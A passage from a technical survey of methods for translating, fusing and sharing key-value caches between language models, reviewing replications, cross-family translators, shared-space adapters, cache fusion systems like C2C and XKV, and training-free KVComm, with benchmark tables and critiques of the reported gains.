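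The two methods differ in where they read the keys. A Qwen3 layer computes a key, normalises its length, rotates it and then stores it. By default, KV-Lingo takes the source's keys before normalisation and inserts the translated keys at the same point in the target, which then applies its own normalisation and rotation.

The second stage is self-distillation, which uses the KL divergence under teacher forcing as a training loss. Each training conversation is split into a prefix, which plays the part of the prompt, and a continuation of n tokens. Training adjusts the maps so that the target's predictions from the translated cache of the prefix come closer to those from its native cache:

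L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ KL( p(· | C_T, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ p(· | Ĉ_T(θ), y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

where θ stands for the weights of the maps, C_T for the target's native cache and yᵢ for the i-th token of the continuation. Suppose the prefix contains "The access code is 7314" and the continuation begins "The code is". With its native cache, the target gives "7314" a high probability as the next token. If its probability is lower with the translated cache, the loss is positive, and training changes the maps to raise it.

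Both models stay frozen. Gradients pass back through the target's layers to the weights in the maps, so training corrects the errors that change the target's predictions and can leave other errors uncorrected. It also trains the maps for all layers together. The method needs no labelled answers, because the standard comes from the target model itself. The drawback is that the target has to run throughout training, whereas the closed-form fit needs the target's cache only once for each text.

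#### The replication

Kvedaras and Rasymas repeated the procedure in both directions between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, whose caches have the same shape. The table shows their results beside the values they quote from the original paper. CoQA is a set of questions about short passages, scored here by F1.

| Measure | 8B → 4B, replication | 8B → 4B, KV-Lingo | 4B → 8B, replication | 4B → 8B, KV-Lingo |
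|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² for keys | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.798 | 0.808 |
| R² for values | 0.658 | 0.693 | 0.646 | 0.676 |
| KL divergence after the closed-form fit (nats) | 0.322 | 0.117 | 0.162 | 0.098 |
| KL divergence after distillation (nats) | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| CoQA F1 after distillation | 0.686 | 0.727 | 0.697 | 0.746 |

The linear fit replicated well, with R² within 0.04 of the original values and close to what the NVIDIA group found with eight source layers for a different Qwen3 pair. The benefit of distillation also replicated, with KL divergence falling by 76% to 83% in all four cases.

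With the distilled maps, the target also retained exact details, recalling an access code every time from prompts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. A language model graded chat answers from 1 to 10, averaging 4.97 for 8B → 4B and 4.73 for 4B → 8B, compared with about 4.8 for Qwen3-4B using its own cache.

The replication's KL divergence after distillation was about twice the original's. Kvedaras and Rasymas trained for 2,000 steps instead of 5,000 and fitted the initial maps on 0.55 million tokens instead of 2.8 million, so more training might close the gap. They also ran the experiment with only one random seed.

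The larger difference existed before distillation. For 8B → 4B, the closed-form fit had nearly three times the KL divergence of the original, although the R² values were almost the same. The divergence also depends on the test conversations, so the two studies are not strictly comparable, but one would expect this gap if R² misses the errors that most affect the target.

The other shortfall was in the CoQA score, which was about 0.07 below the 0.763 that Qwen3-4B reached with its own cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas attribute this to longer answers, since F1 falls when a correct answer contains extra words. The share of answers that contained the correct one supports this explanation. It was 80.7% for 8B → 4B and 82.3% for 4B → 8B, compared with 82.0% for Qwen3-4B alone.

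For 4B → 8B, however, the source is Qwen3-4B, which a target with twice as many parameters should easily match. The larger model did about as well from the translated cache as the smaller one would have done by continuing the conversation itself. These figures do not show how much of its own ability the 8B model retained.

Reading keys before normalisation also requires access to the model's internals while it runs, and ordinary serving software keeps only the finished keys. Kvedaras and Rasymas therefore trained a second set of maps that read and wrote the stored cache directly. Recall of the access code was 100% in one direction and 97.8% in the other, and the chat grades were 4.81 and 4.84. The CoQA score for 4B → 8B dropped to 0.544, but the answers were again longer and contained the correct one about as often as before. For this pair, and for prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, a translator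 could work from the cache a server already holds.

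## Translating caches across model families and attention designs

KV-Lingo, *CacheBridge* and the linear maps of Heo and colleagues only connect models that split text into the same tokens and store keys and values for each token. Models from different families can differ in their tokens, number of layers and arrangement of heads, and many of the newest models cache something other than plain keys and values.

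### Tokens, layers and heads that do not match

*Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yun, Lim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the token problem with the sentence "The unbelievable result."

| Token ends at character | Token in Ministral 3 | Token in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The | The |
| 9 | unbel | – |
| 12 | iev | – |
| 16 | able | unbelievable |
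| 23 | result | result |
| 24 | . | . |

In a transfer from Qwen3 to Ministral 3, pairing tokens by their position in the sequence would match Ministral's "iev" with Qwen's "result", and the error grows along the text. HeteroFold instead pairs tokens that end at the same character. If a target token has no counterpart, it uses the source's state at the last boundary the two models share. In the word "unbelievable", Ministral's tokens "unbel" and "iev" therefore both get Qwen's state for "The", and only "able" gets a state that includes information about the word. Gorbett and Jana's rule used the next shared boundary, which gave target tokens information from later text. Using the previous boundary avoids that but leaves some tokens with outdated states.

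HeteroFold handles differences in depth and heads by predicting each target layer from three source layers and letting every target head draw on all the heads in those layers. Yun and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in a transfer from Ministral 3 14B to Llama 3.1 8B. The full method solved 63% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to 46% with a single source layer, 27% without mixing between heads, and 7% with tokens paired by number. Pairing heads by number, as *CacheBridge* does within a family, is therefore unlikely to work between families.

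The kind of map also mattered. HeteroFold rescales both models' states so that they vary equally in every direction, finds the Procrustes rotation between them, and then restores the target's spread. Ridge regression shrinks its predictions towards the average, as it did in Plato's Key. On ARC-Challenge, where the answer is a single letter, the rotation scored 90% and ridge regression on the same inputs scored 87%. On GSM8K, where the target has to write out a solution, the rotation scored 63% and ridge regression 5%. But Heo's recipe, which uses ridge regression with eight source layers, reached 53% with the same token pairing, so shrinkage alone cannot explain the low score.

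The table compares the target's accuracy with its own cache and with HeteroFold's. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about long texts.

| Source → target | GSM8K, own cache | GSM8K, translated | QuALITY, own cache | QuALITY, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B → Qwen3 4B | 90 | 89 | 71 | 76 |
| Ministral 3 14B → Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 63 | 75 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Qwen3 4B | 90 | 71 | 71 | 63 |
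| Llama 3.1 8B → Ministral 3 14B | 95 | 72 | 83 | 72 |
| Qwen3 4B → Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 55 | 75 | 63 |
| Qwen3 4B → Ministral 3 14B | 95 | 77 | 83 | 66 |

In every translation direction, the target with a translated cache solved fewer GSM8K problems than either model alone. On QuALITY, both smaller targets did better with Ministral's cache than with their own. Ministral had processed the question as well as the text, so its cache may already have contained the answer. Translation was up to 10.7 times as fast as prefill at 32,768 tokens.

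*A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results with a large source model. Qwen2.5 7B scored 44.0% with a cache from Llama 3.1 70B and 45.7% with its own, and the handoff took 138 milliseconds instead of 899.

### A shared space for several models

In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) propose a shared space for caches, which avoids fitting a separate map for every pair of source and target models. Each model gets two adapters, one that converts its cache into the shared space and one that converts it back. The shared space has one fixed-size vector per token, with no division into layers. Each adapter is a transformer about a quarter of the size of the model it serves.

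Dery and colleagues considered two training losses. The reconstruction loss compares the translated cache with the target's native cache:

L_recon = Σ ‖Out_T(In_S(C_S)) − C_T‖²

Here In_S is the source's adapter into the shared space, Out_T is the target's adapter out of it, and the sum runs over pairs of models. The suffix language-modelling loss instead splits a text in two. The source reads the first part, and the target has to predict the second part from the translated cache:

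L_suffix = −Σ ln p_T(yᵢ | Out_T(In_S(C_S)), y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is the i-th token of the second part. The reconstruction loss needs to know which source token corresponds to which target token. The suffix loss does not, because each model tokenizes a different part of the text. If the source splits "The access code is" into four tokens and the target would have used five, the target can still learn to predict what follows from the four translated entries.

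Unlike KV-Lingo's self-distillation, the suffix loss trains the adapters to predict the actual text, so they can improve on the target model's own predictions. In one comparison, training on the suffix loss alone gave a prediction loss of 3.41 nats per token, and adding the reconstruction loss at full weight raised it to 3.63.

All the experiments used Gemma-2 models of 100 to 400 million parameters that shared one vocabulary, so they did not test the method across tokenizers. The closest test used a Spanish and a Russian model fine-tuned from the same parent. The Spanish model read the beginning of a text, and the Russian model learned to continue the Russian version from the translated cache, although the tokens in the two versions did not correspond.

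Copying the cache unchanged between two 200-million-parameter models with different random seeds raised the target's loss from 3.089 to 4.941. A linear map brought the loss back to 3.090, and the largest adapters lowered it to 3.056, below the target's original loss. That last improvement may not come from the source model. The largest set of adapters had 645 million parameters in total, over three times as many as either model, and was trained to predict text. In other experiments, passing a model's own cache into the shared space and back also improved its predictions, much as accuracy rose when Smith's group stitched a network to itself.

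The main advantage of a shared space is that the number of maps grows more slowly as models are added. Direct translation among N models takes N(N − 1) maps, while a shared space takes 2N adapters, so 20 models need 380 maps or 40 adapters. Each new model needs only two more adapters. Dery and colleagues added a fourth model to a pool of three and trained its adapters with only two of the others. Translation between the new model and the remaining one still worked, with a mild loss of quality. But each adapter is a quarter of its model's size, so it can take much more memory and compute than a direct linear map such as Heo's.

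### Mixture-of-Translators

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, return to direct translation with a system called Mixture-of-Translators (MoT). It has several translators for each source and target, and a small gating network scores them for every token. The K best-scoring translators each convert the token's entry z, and MoT averages the results:

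MoT(z) = Σ gₘ(z) · Trₘ(z)

where the weights gₘ add up to 1. In the main experiments MoT had two translators and used one per token. This routing contributed little. In six pairs of smaller models, going from one translator to two raised F1 by at most 0.01.

MoT translates only about 30% of the layers, in one continuous block. The target model then passes the whole context through its own layers, using the translated cache entries inside the block and computing its own entries in the other layers. To save time, most layers attend only to the positions that were most important in the source model. Because the target still processes the context, much of its accuracy could come from the layers it computes itself. Replacing the translated block with entries from an unrelated text would show how much.

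The context correction loss trains the translators to keep the target's later layers close to their native states:

L_CC = Σ ‖ĥₗ − hₗ‖²

Here hₗ is the target's native activation at layer l, ĥₗ is its activation with the translated block in place, and the sum runs over the layers above the first translated one. In practice, Lee and colleagues compare keys and values instead of activations and add a suffix loss like Dery's.

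The MoT experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. In the table, accuracy is averaged over three tests with fixed answers, and F1 over two tests where the answer is a phrase from a passage.

| Source → target | Accuracy, own cache | Accuracy, MoT | F1, own cache | F1, MoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Gemma | 43.4 | 43.3 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 43.4 | 41.0 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
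| Gemma → Llama | 67.4 | 57.2 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Qwen → Llama | 67.4 | 66.2 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama → Qwen | 71.6 | 71.2 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 71.6 | 66.6 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Lee and colleagues report that MoT recovers 95.0% of native accuracy and 120.6% of native F1. The F1 figure is the average of six ratios, and it depends heavily on Qwen's low native F1 of 0.24. Dividing MoT's average F1 by the average native F1 gives about 115%.

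Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.53 when MoT translated Llama's cache into Llama's own format, so a score above 100% need not mean that the target gained information from the source. Lee and colleagues suggest that translation may act as regularization that emphasises relevant information. A simpler possibility is that it changes how the target phrases its answers, since extra words lower F1. When Kvedaras and Rasymas translated a cache for Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL, its answers shortened from 8.0 tokens to 5.1 and its F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.70, but the share of answers containing the correct one fell from 82% to 78%. Accuracy in Lee's fixed-answer tests does not depend on length in this way. Average accuracy over the three tests never exceeded the native level in any of the six pairs, although accuracy on single tests exceeded it by up to three points.

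The comparison with other methods is less informative. Lee and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, and the best of them, Interlat, averaged 39.1% accuracy and an F1 of 0.12, against 57.6% and 0.42 for MoT. They had to rebuild Dery's shared-space method from the paper, and their version scored 0% on all three fixed-answer tests for several model pairs, even when translating Llama's cache for Llama itself. Guessing would have scored about 50% on the yes-or-no test, so the target model was probably not producing valid answers. Lee's group trained every system for 500 steps on batches of 16 short texts, while Dery's group used 50,000 steps and batches of at least 256. These scores are therefore poor evidence against a shared space.

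MoT needs a separate set of translators for each source-target pair. To save memory, Lee and colleagues store a shared context only in one hub model's format and translate it when another model needs it. If every transfer went through the hub, N models would need 2(N − 1) sets, but a transfer between two non-hub models would require two translations.

### Latents, recurrent states and index keys

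Models can also differ in the kind of object they cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas studied three alternatives to plain keys and values:

- **Compressed latents.** Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one vector per token and layer, and the model computes the keys and values of all heads from it. The vector has 576 numbers in the Kimi models they tested, compared with 2,048 for one layer's keys and values in Qwen3-8B.
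- **Recurrent states.** Linear-attention layers store no separate entry for each token. Each head has one matrix of fixed size, and every new token weakens its old contents a little and writes something new into it.
- **Index keys.** Sparse attention adds a small key for each token. The model scores these keys first, then attends only to the highest-scoring tokens, about 2,000 in current designs.

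A linear map can convert latents one token at a time, but it cannot produce a recurrent state this way because the state combines all the tokens. The two models in each pair shared a tokenizer, so these experiments test conversion between kinds of cached object separately from the problem of matching tokens.

#### The access code

In the hardest direction, the source was Kimi-VL, which has 27 MLA layers. The target was Kimi-Linear, with 7 MLA layers and 20 recurrent ones. After reading "The access code is 7314", the source has 27 × 5 = 135 latents. The target needs 35 latents and 20 recurrent states, each with 32 × 128 × 128 = 524,288 numbers. The translation takes three steps:

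1. Linear maps turn the source's latents into the 35 target latents.
2. For each recurrent layer, another linear map predicts the input the layer would have received at each token. The target runs its own recurrence over these predicted inputs and stores the final state. Kvedaras and Rasymas call this replay.
3. The target processes the marker that opens its answer and begins to write.

In a test with six-digit codes in prompts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the target recalled the code exactly in only 9 of 100 cases, though it got about 60% of the digits right. If errors were independent, all six digits would be right only 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the time, so the target had evidently found the code but could not copy it precisely.

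Kvedaras and Rasymas solved this by giving the translator the prompt's tokens, which they recovered from the cache. Kimi-VL computes each first-layer latent before any attention, so the latent depends only on its token. They computed this latent for all 163,840 vocabulary entries and matched each cached first-layer latent to the nearest one. In the example, the fifth latent is closest to the one for "7314", so the translator adds the target model's own embedding of "7314" to the input of every map.

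Exact recall rose from 0.09 to 0.99. At 64,000 tokens, eight times the length of the longest training prompt, the number of codes recalled rose from 0 of 12 to 10, and to all 12 when the serving software supplied the tokens directly. The KL divergence changed much less, from 0.103 to 0.082 nats, so it would have been a poor indicator of the recall failure. The translated latents caused the failure, not the recurrent states. Without the token information, replacing the latents of a single deep layer with native ones restored perfect recall, while replacing all 20 recurrent states did not help.

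A server already holds the text, so it can pass on the tokens with little extra work. But a result obtained with the tokens is weaker evidence that the two models' representations are similar, because some of the information comes from the target's own embeddings.

The target still did worse on GSM8K, solving 82% of problems compared with 89.5% from its own cache. The source alone solved 80%. Translating in the opposite direction was easier because Kimi-VL has no recurrent states to fill. Kimi-VL recalled every code, and none of its task scores was significantly lower than with its own cache.

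#### Copying a recurrent state

If both models have recurrent states of the same shape, the translator can copy them. Kvedaras and Rasymas copied the states between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, two generations with the same layout, and translated the keys and values of the ordinary attention layers with linear maps. Copying the states unchanged gave a KL divergence of 0.019 nats. Multiplying each head's state matrix S by two fitted matrices, Ŝ = A·S·B, lowered it to 0.016. Task scores were close to the target's native scores in both directions. When the states were left empty, the target's output no longer followed the conversation.

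In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) found something similar when transferring from a 4B to a 9B Qwen3.5 model. Adding the recurrent states to a translated attention cache lowered the prediction loss by 0.75 nats per token, and copying the states worked better than the learned maps Villani tried. The result covers only one transfer direction under teacher forcing, and the target model performed far below its native level.

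Copying should fail if the two models' coordinates are unrelated, as in the toy example with the 90-degree turn. These Qwen models therefore seem to share coordinates to some extent, but not every model in the family does. When Kvedaras and Rasymas copied states from Qwen3.8-27B into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a different design, the divergence was 3.90 nats.

Copying also takes the same time for any prompt length, while replay processes every token. At 32,000 tokens, the pair that used copying started to answer 33 times sooner than with a normal prefill, while the pair that used replay started only 3.8 times sooner.

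#### Predicting index keys

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also uses sparse attention and needs index keys to select tokens, but Qwen3.8-27B has none to translate. Kvedaras and Rasymas predicted the index keys from the translated keys and the target's token embeddings. A small error in these predictions could push the access code out of the selected tokens.

They first tested the predicted index keys alone, keeping the rest of the target's native cache. At 64,000 tokens, the predicted keys selected only 63% of the blocks of text that the native keys selected. Yet recall matched in 91 of 92 prompts across all lengths, because the block with the code nearly always scored far above the cut-off. With a fully translated cache, the target recalled 86% of the codes using predicted index keys and 87% using native ones. Leaving the recurrent states empty cut recall to 13%, although the KL divergence rose only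 from 0.063 to 0.078. This experiment used one pair of models and one random seed.

### Traits that travel with the state

A translated cache can also change how the target model behaves. On CoQA, a test of questions about short passages, Qwen3.5 begins 32% of its answers with a space, and Qwen3.8 never does. With states copied from Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 began 28% of its answers with a space. The fitted correction removed these leading spaces.

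In the other direction, Qwen3.5 refused to reveal 6 of 100 access codes, saying they were sensitive. It never refused with its own cache, while the source model, Qwen3.8, refused twice. Kvedaras and Rasymas conclude that the state carried over some of the source's safety policy. However, the refusals appeared only with the corrected states, not with plain copies, and were more frequent than the source's own. The correction may have amplified the tendency to refuse or caused some of the refusals itself.

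Answer length also moved towards the source model's when caches were translated in either direction between the Kimi models. Kimi-VL's answers became shorter, as described above, while Kimi-Linear's grew from about 4.5 tokens to 9.5. The training data probably contributed to this increase, because the translator learned from chat conversations and the answers grew longer as training continued. Accuracy or KL divergence alone would not have revealed these changes in behaviour in either pair. A service that passes caches between models would have to test for them separately, especially if the models have different safety training.

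### Recovering prompts from a cache

The method that identified "7314" can also recover prompt text from a cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas fitted a linear map from each layer's cached vectors to the model's token embeddings, then chose the nearest token. This recovered every token from Kimi-VL's first layer, and 97.5% and 93.4% from the next two. Across all the models tested, the method recovered at least 20% of tokens from every layer that stored an entry per token, and 50% to 80% from most. A more sophisticated decoder would probably recover more. Converting a prompt into a cache therefore does not anonymise it, and anyone who stores or sends a cache should protect it as carefully as the text.

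## Cache-to-Cache: adding one model's cache to another's

In cache fusion, unlike cache translation, the target model also reads the prompt. This saves no prefill, but the source's cache may improve the target's answer, and the source doesn't have to write a message. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, introduced C2C, the best-known system of this kind.

### Two preliminary experiments

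Fu and colleagues first tested whether a cache can improve without getting longer. Putting solved examples before a question often raises accuracy, either because the model attends to the examples as it answers or because the examples change the keys and values of the question's own tokens. The researchers let a model read examples and a question, then deleted the examples' cache entries before it answered. On MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU, the model scored 58.4% without examples, 63.4% with them and 62.3% after the deletion, so about four-fifths of the benefit came from changes to the question's own entries. Changing the entries of one layer at a time raised accuracy for only two of the 28 layers, and by at most 0.1 points.

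The second experiment tested whether one model's cache can be converted into another's. A small network learned to turn the last-layer cache of Qwen3-4B into that of Qwen3-0.6B by minimising the squared error. In a two-dimensional plot of 300 samples, the two models' original caches lay far apart, while the converted ones fell inside the target's region but covered only part of it. Fu's group took this partial coverage to mean that the two models encode context differently. But fitting by squared error would shrink the area covered by the converted caches in any case, as it shortened the mapped vectors in Plato's Key. The plot also cannot show whether the target could use the converted caches.

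### How the fuser works

For each target layer, C2C computes an update from both caches and adds it to the target's own:

C′ₙ = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₘ)

Here Cₙ is the target's cache at layer n, Sₘ is the source's cache at the matching layer m, and Fₙ is the trained fuser. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Align the tokens.** C2C converts each target token back to text and splits that text with the source's tokenizer. If this gives several source tokens, it keeps the longest. "Unbelievable", a single token in Qwen3, would be paired with Ministral's "unbel" and not with "iev" or "able". C2C pads the markers that separate turns in a chat to equal length.
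2. **Pair the layers, starting from the last.** With Qwen3-4B as the source and Qwen3-0.6B as the target, layer 36 goes with layer 28, layer 35 with layer 27, and so on. The source's first eight layers have no partner.
3. **Project and fuse.** The fuser joins the two models' keys for a token into one vector, projects it to the target's width and mixes it with a small neural network. The result is a proposed update, Δ. A separate network does the same for the values.
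4. **Weight the update.** A second branch computes a weight α for each attention head from the same mixed vector, so the strength of the update depends on the input.
5. **Apply the gate.** Each layer has a learned gate g that decides whether to use the update at all. During training it can take values between 0 and 1, which lets gradients adjust it, but it gradually sharpens into a choice between 0 and 1.

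The new key is then

K′ = K + g·α·Δ

Suppose the target's key is (2, 1), the proposed update is (1, −2) and the weight is 0.5. If the gate is open, half the update is added to the key, giving (2.5, 0). If the gate is closed, the key stays at (2, 1).

Both language models stay frozen, and the fuser trains on the ordinary next-token loss:

L = −Σ ln p(yᵢ | C′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the target's prediction and yᵢ is the i-th token of a reference response. The main fusers trained on 500,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a general instruction dataset. Most of the benefit came early. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the source, accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 44.3% after 300 steps, or about seven GPU-hours, and 42.9% after all 1,929.

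Like Dery's suffix loss, C2C's loss can make the target perform better than it did with its own cache. But the fuser can also learn answering patterns unrelated to the source.

### Accuracy and speed

The main tests were OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge (science questions), MMLU-Redux, and C-Eval (general knowledge in Chinese), all multiple choice. The target, always Qwen3-0.6B, wrote an answer of at most 64 tokens, from which Fu and colleagues extracted the chosen letter. On its own, it averaged 37.0% accuracy and took just under 0.3 seconds per question. The table gives averages over the four tests, calculated from the separate results.

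| Source | Source alone (%) | Text message (%) | C2C (%) | Time with text (s) | Time with C2C (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41.6 | 42.6 | 48.0 | 1.21 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.4 | 42.4 | 46.6 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 2.6 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 5.69 | 0.40 |

With each of the three source models, C2C did better than either model alone and better than having the source send a text message. It was also faster than text because the source did not have to generate anything. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen2.5 0.5B took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

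The 2.6% for Qwen3 4B Base is far below the 25% expected from guessing. This model has had no instruction training and often ignored the required answer format, so the test also measures whether a model follows the prompt. The target, Qwen3-0.6B, may have had a milder form of this problem. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) tested it on three of the four benchmarks, using different prompts and comparing the model's scores for the option letters. It averaged 49.8% by itself, about the same as the 50.0% it reached with C2C and Qwen2.5 0.5B in Fu's tests. The set-ups differ too much for a precise comparison, but part of C2C's gain may come from correcting a poor response to one prompt.

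The ablations support this. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the target on the same data without a source, and they trained a fuser with a second copy of the target as its source.

| Set-up | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Target alone | 37.0 |
| Target fine-tuned, no source | 41.5 |
| C2C with a copy of the target as source | 46.4 |
| C2C with Qwen2.5 0.5B as source | 48.0 |

Cache-to-Cache got its best result on all four tests with a different model as the source, and concludes that this model contributes complementary understanding. However, using a different model accounts for at most 1.5 of the 11.0 points gained, because a copy of the target, which has no knowledge of its own to add, produced a gain of 9.5.

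A much stronger source raised the target's accuracy more. With the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B, which averaged 76.6% alone, the target reached 51.4% with the standard fuser and 68.7% with a more complex one that first converts the source's cache to the target's dimensions. Fine-tuning the target alone gave far lower accuracy, so the source must have contributed something. On a four-option question, however, transferring only the source's choice of letter would be enough to produce this gain. The source alone was also more accurate than the fused system and about as fast, so a service with both models would do better to let the source answer.

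Another ablation removed parts of the fuser. When the projected source cache replaced the target's own, accuracy averaged 20.7%, worse than guessing. Adding an update to the target's cache instead gave 44.9%, and the gates raised this to 48.0%. It is unclear how the gates helped, because more than 98% of them stayed open in the fusers trained on OpenHermes. In fusers trained on MMLU-style questions, about half stayed open.

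Two further tests required longer answers. Answers on LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents, could be up to 2,048 tokens long. With Qwen2.5 0.5B as the source, C2C scored 37.3 on documents of up to 4,000 tokens, compared with 33.5 for text and 30.5 for the target alone. On documents of over 8,000 tokens, it scored 30.7, compared with 25.6 for text and 26.0 for the target alone. The fuser had trained on other examples from the same benchmark. With Qwen3-4B as the source, C2C's average lead over text was only 1.8 points. C2C solved 62.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 61.2% for a system in which one model explained the problem in writing and another solved it.

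Fusion can also pass on mistakes. Qwen3-0.6B correctly chose $2,500 in an accounting question, but Qwen2.5-0.5B chose $3,700. After receiving either a written message or a fused cache from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 also chose $3,700.

### A smaller adapter

C2C's fuser for Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B has 478 million parameters, nearly as many as either model. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) cuts this to 19.4 million, about 4% as many. A token's key and value come from the same activation, so the paper's adapter, LCF, handles them together. For each token and layer, LCF joins both models' keys and values into a vector of 2,304 numbers and compresses it to 128. It then splits the 128 numbers into two halves and expands one into an update for the key and the other into an update for the value.

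On a weighted average of four multiple-choice tests, with weights set by the number of questions, LCF scored 31.9%, C2C 29.1% and the target alone 23.6%. Keeping the adapter in only nine of the 28 layers cut its size to 13 MB, against 956 MB for C2C, and LCF still scored 31.3%. A wider version with 256 numbers reached 32.9%. On two of the tests, this version scored higher than always choosing the better of the two models' answers would. Rossi and colleagues suggest that this could come from transfer or from a shift in how the target chooses between options. All these results are for one pair of small models.

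### When each model has read something different

C2C and LCF both need the two models to read the same text. This limits what their results can show about the information in a cache, because a target that has read the text can evidently do without most of what the source sends. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of Qwen3-4B, whose cache has 288 groups of keys and values, one for each key-value head in each layer. When the target had also read the problem, keeping 10 groups and setting the rest to zero gave 88.3% on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. Accuracy remained low even with 150 groups when the target had not read the problem.

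In practice, agents often hold different documents, so *Latent Cache Flow* includes a second version, LCF-X, that does not match tokens. In each layer and head, a learned query attends to the source's cache entries and averages them into one summary per passage. A second query combines these summaries into a single key and value, which the adapter uses when updating every position in the target's cache.

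The test used HotpotQA questions whose answers depend on two paragraphs. Each of two copies of Qwen3-0.6B read five paragraphs, including one of the two needed. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

| What the target had | F1 | Exact match (%) | Time to first token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own five paragraphs | 24.6 | 14.5 | 14 |
| All ten paragraphs | 30.0 | 16.8 | 18 |
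| Five, and a message of up to 200 tokens | 32.7 | 20.5 | 410 |
| Five, and LCF-X | 35.1 | 25.3 | 48 |

LCF-X outperformed even the target that had read everything, so missing evidence cannot explain that gap. However, only LCF-X had been trained on HotpotQA questions, about 70,000 of them. After the first token, the target took about 46 ms to finish its answer with LCF-X and 90 ms with only its own five paragraphs, so its answers with LCF-X were probably shorter, which tends to raise both scores. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of transferred information from that of adapting the target.

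#### XKV

LCF-X summarises the source's cache without regard to what the target already has. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, proposed a method called XKV that takes both caches into account:

1. Learned queries reduce each model's cache to between one and three summaries per layer and head.
2. A learned matrix converts the source's layers to the target's number of layers. A small network then merges the two models' summaries into one memory vector for each target layer, and self-attention lets these vectors exchange information.
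3. Every position in the target's cache attends to this memory and receives its own update.

The models can differ in tokenizer, depth and head size. Liu's group tested all nine ordered pairs of Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, including each model with itself. Both models in a pair saw the question, but each saw only part of the evidence. The averages over the nine pairs are F1 scores when the target model writes an answer and accuracy when it chooses from given options.

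| Test | Answer | Text | LCF-X | XKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPES | Written | 49.3 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| MuSiQue | Written | 16.9 | 18.5 | 19.6 |
| HotpotQA | Written | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| QASC | Chosen | 76.9 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| StrategyQA | Chosen | 63.9 | 61.2 | 65.0 |

XKV took 168 ms per question, compared with 228 ms for LCF-X and 1,140 ms for text. It was also the smallest adapter, with 4.6 million parameters. Using the target's cache when building the memory added only about half a point on the three tests where Liu's group removed this step.

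The results for separate pairs leave it unclear how much of XKV's gain comes from the source model. On HotpotQA, replacing Qwen3-0.6B with the larger Llama model as the source raised the score for every target by 6 to 8 points with text, but by less than one point with XKV. All the sources may pass on the evidence equally well, or much of the score may come from training on the task. *kvloom*, an independent implementation of XKV, uses a separately trained adapter for every model pair and dataset. Across its 30 combinations, the average score was 45.1 for the target alone and 59.6 with XKV, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the source either.

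### Sharing a cache without training

KVComm avoids this problem by training nothing. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, placed the source's keys and values in front of the target's own at selected layers:

K ← [K_S; K_T] and V ← [V_S; V_T]

The target's own cache entries stay unchanged, and its attention determines how much weight the added entries get. The added entries aren't converted, so this works only between copies of one model or models fine-tuned from the same base.

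To decide which layers to share, KVComm gives each layer l a score:

S(l) = w·A(l) + (1 − w)·exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

A(l) measures how strongly the question's tokens attend to the source's text at layer l, rescaled from 0 to 1. The second term favours layers near a chosen depth μ, because Shi's group expected the middle layers to hold the most transferable meaning. The weight w balances the two terms, and σ sets how quickly the preference fades with distance from μ. One example question was enough to choose the layers for a whole test.

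The source model read the documents and the target model read only the question. The F1 scores below are for two models fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. In the first test, the question is which country a person is in, given a nearby landmark.

| What the target had | Countries | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Question and written messages | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
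| Question and 30% of the source's layers | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Question and 70% of the source's layers | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Question and the documents themselves | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

This is clearer evidence that a cache carries information than the C2C results, because the target had not seen the documents and no adapter had learned the task. But sharing more layers did not always help. With a pair of Falcon models, the score on the countries test fell from 0.46 to 0.19 when the share of layers rose from 30% to 70%.

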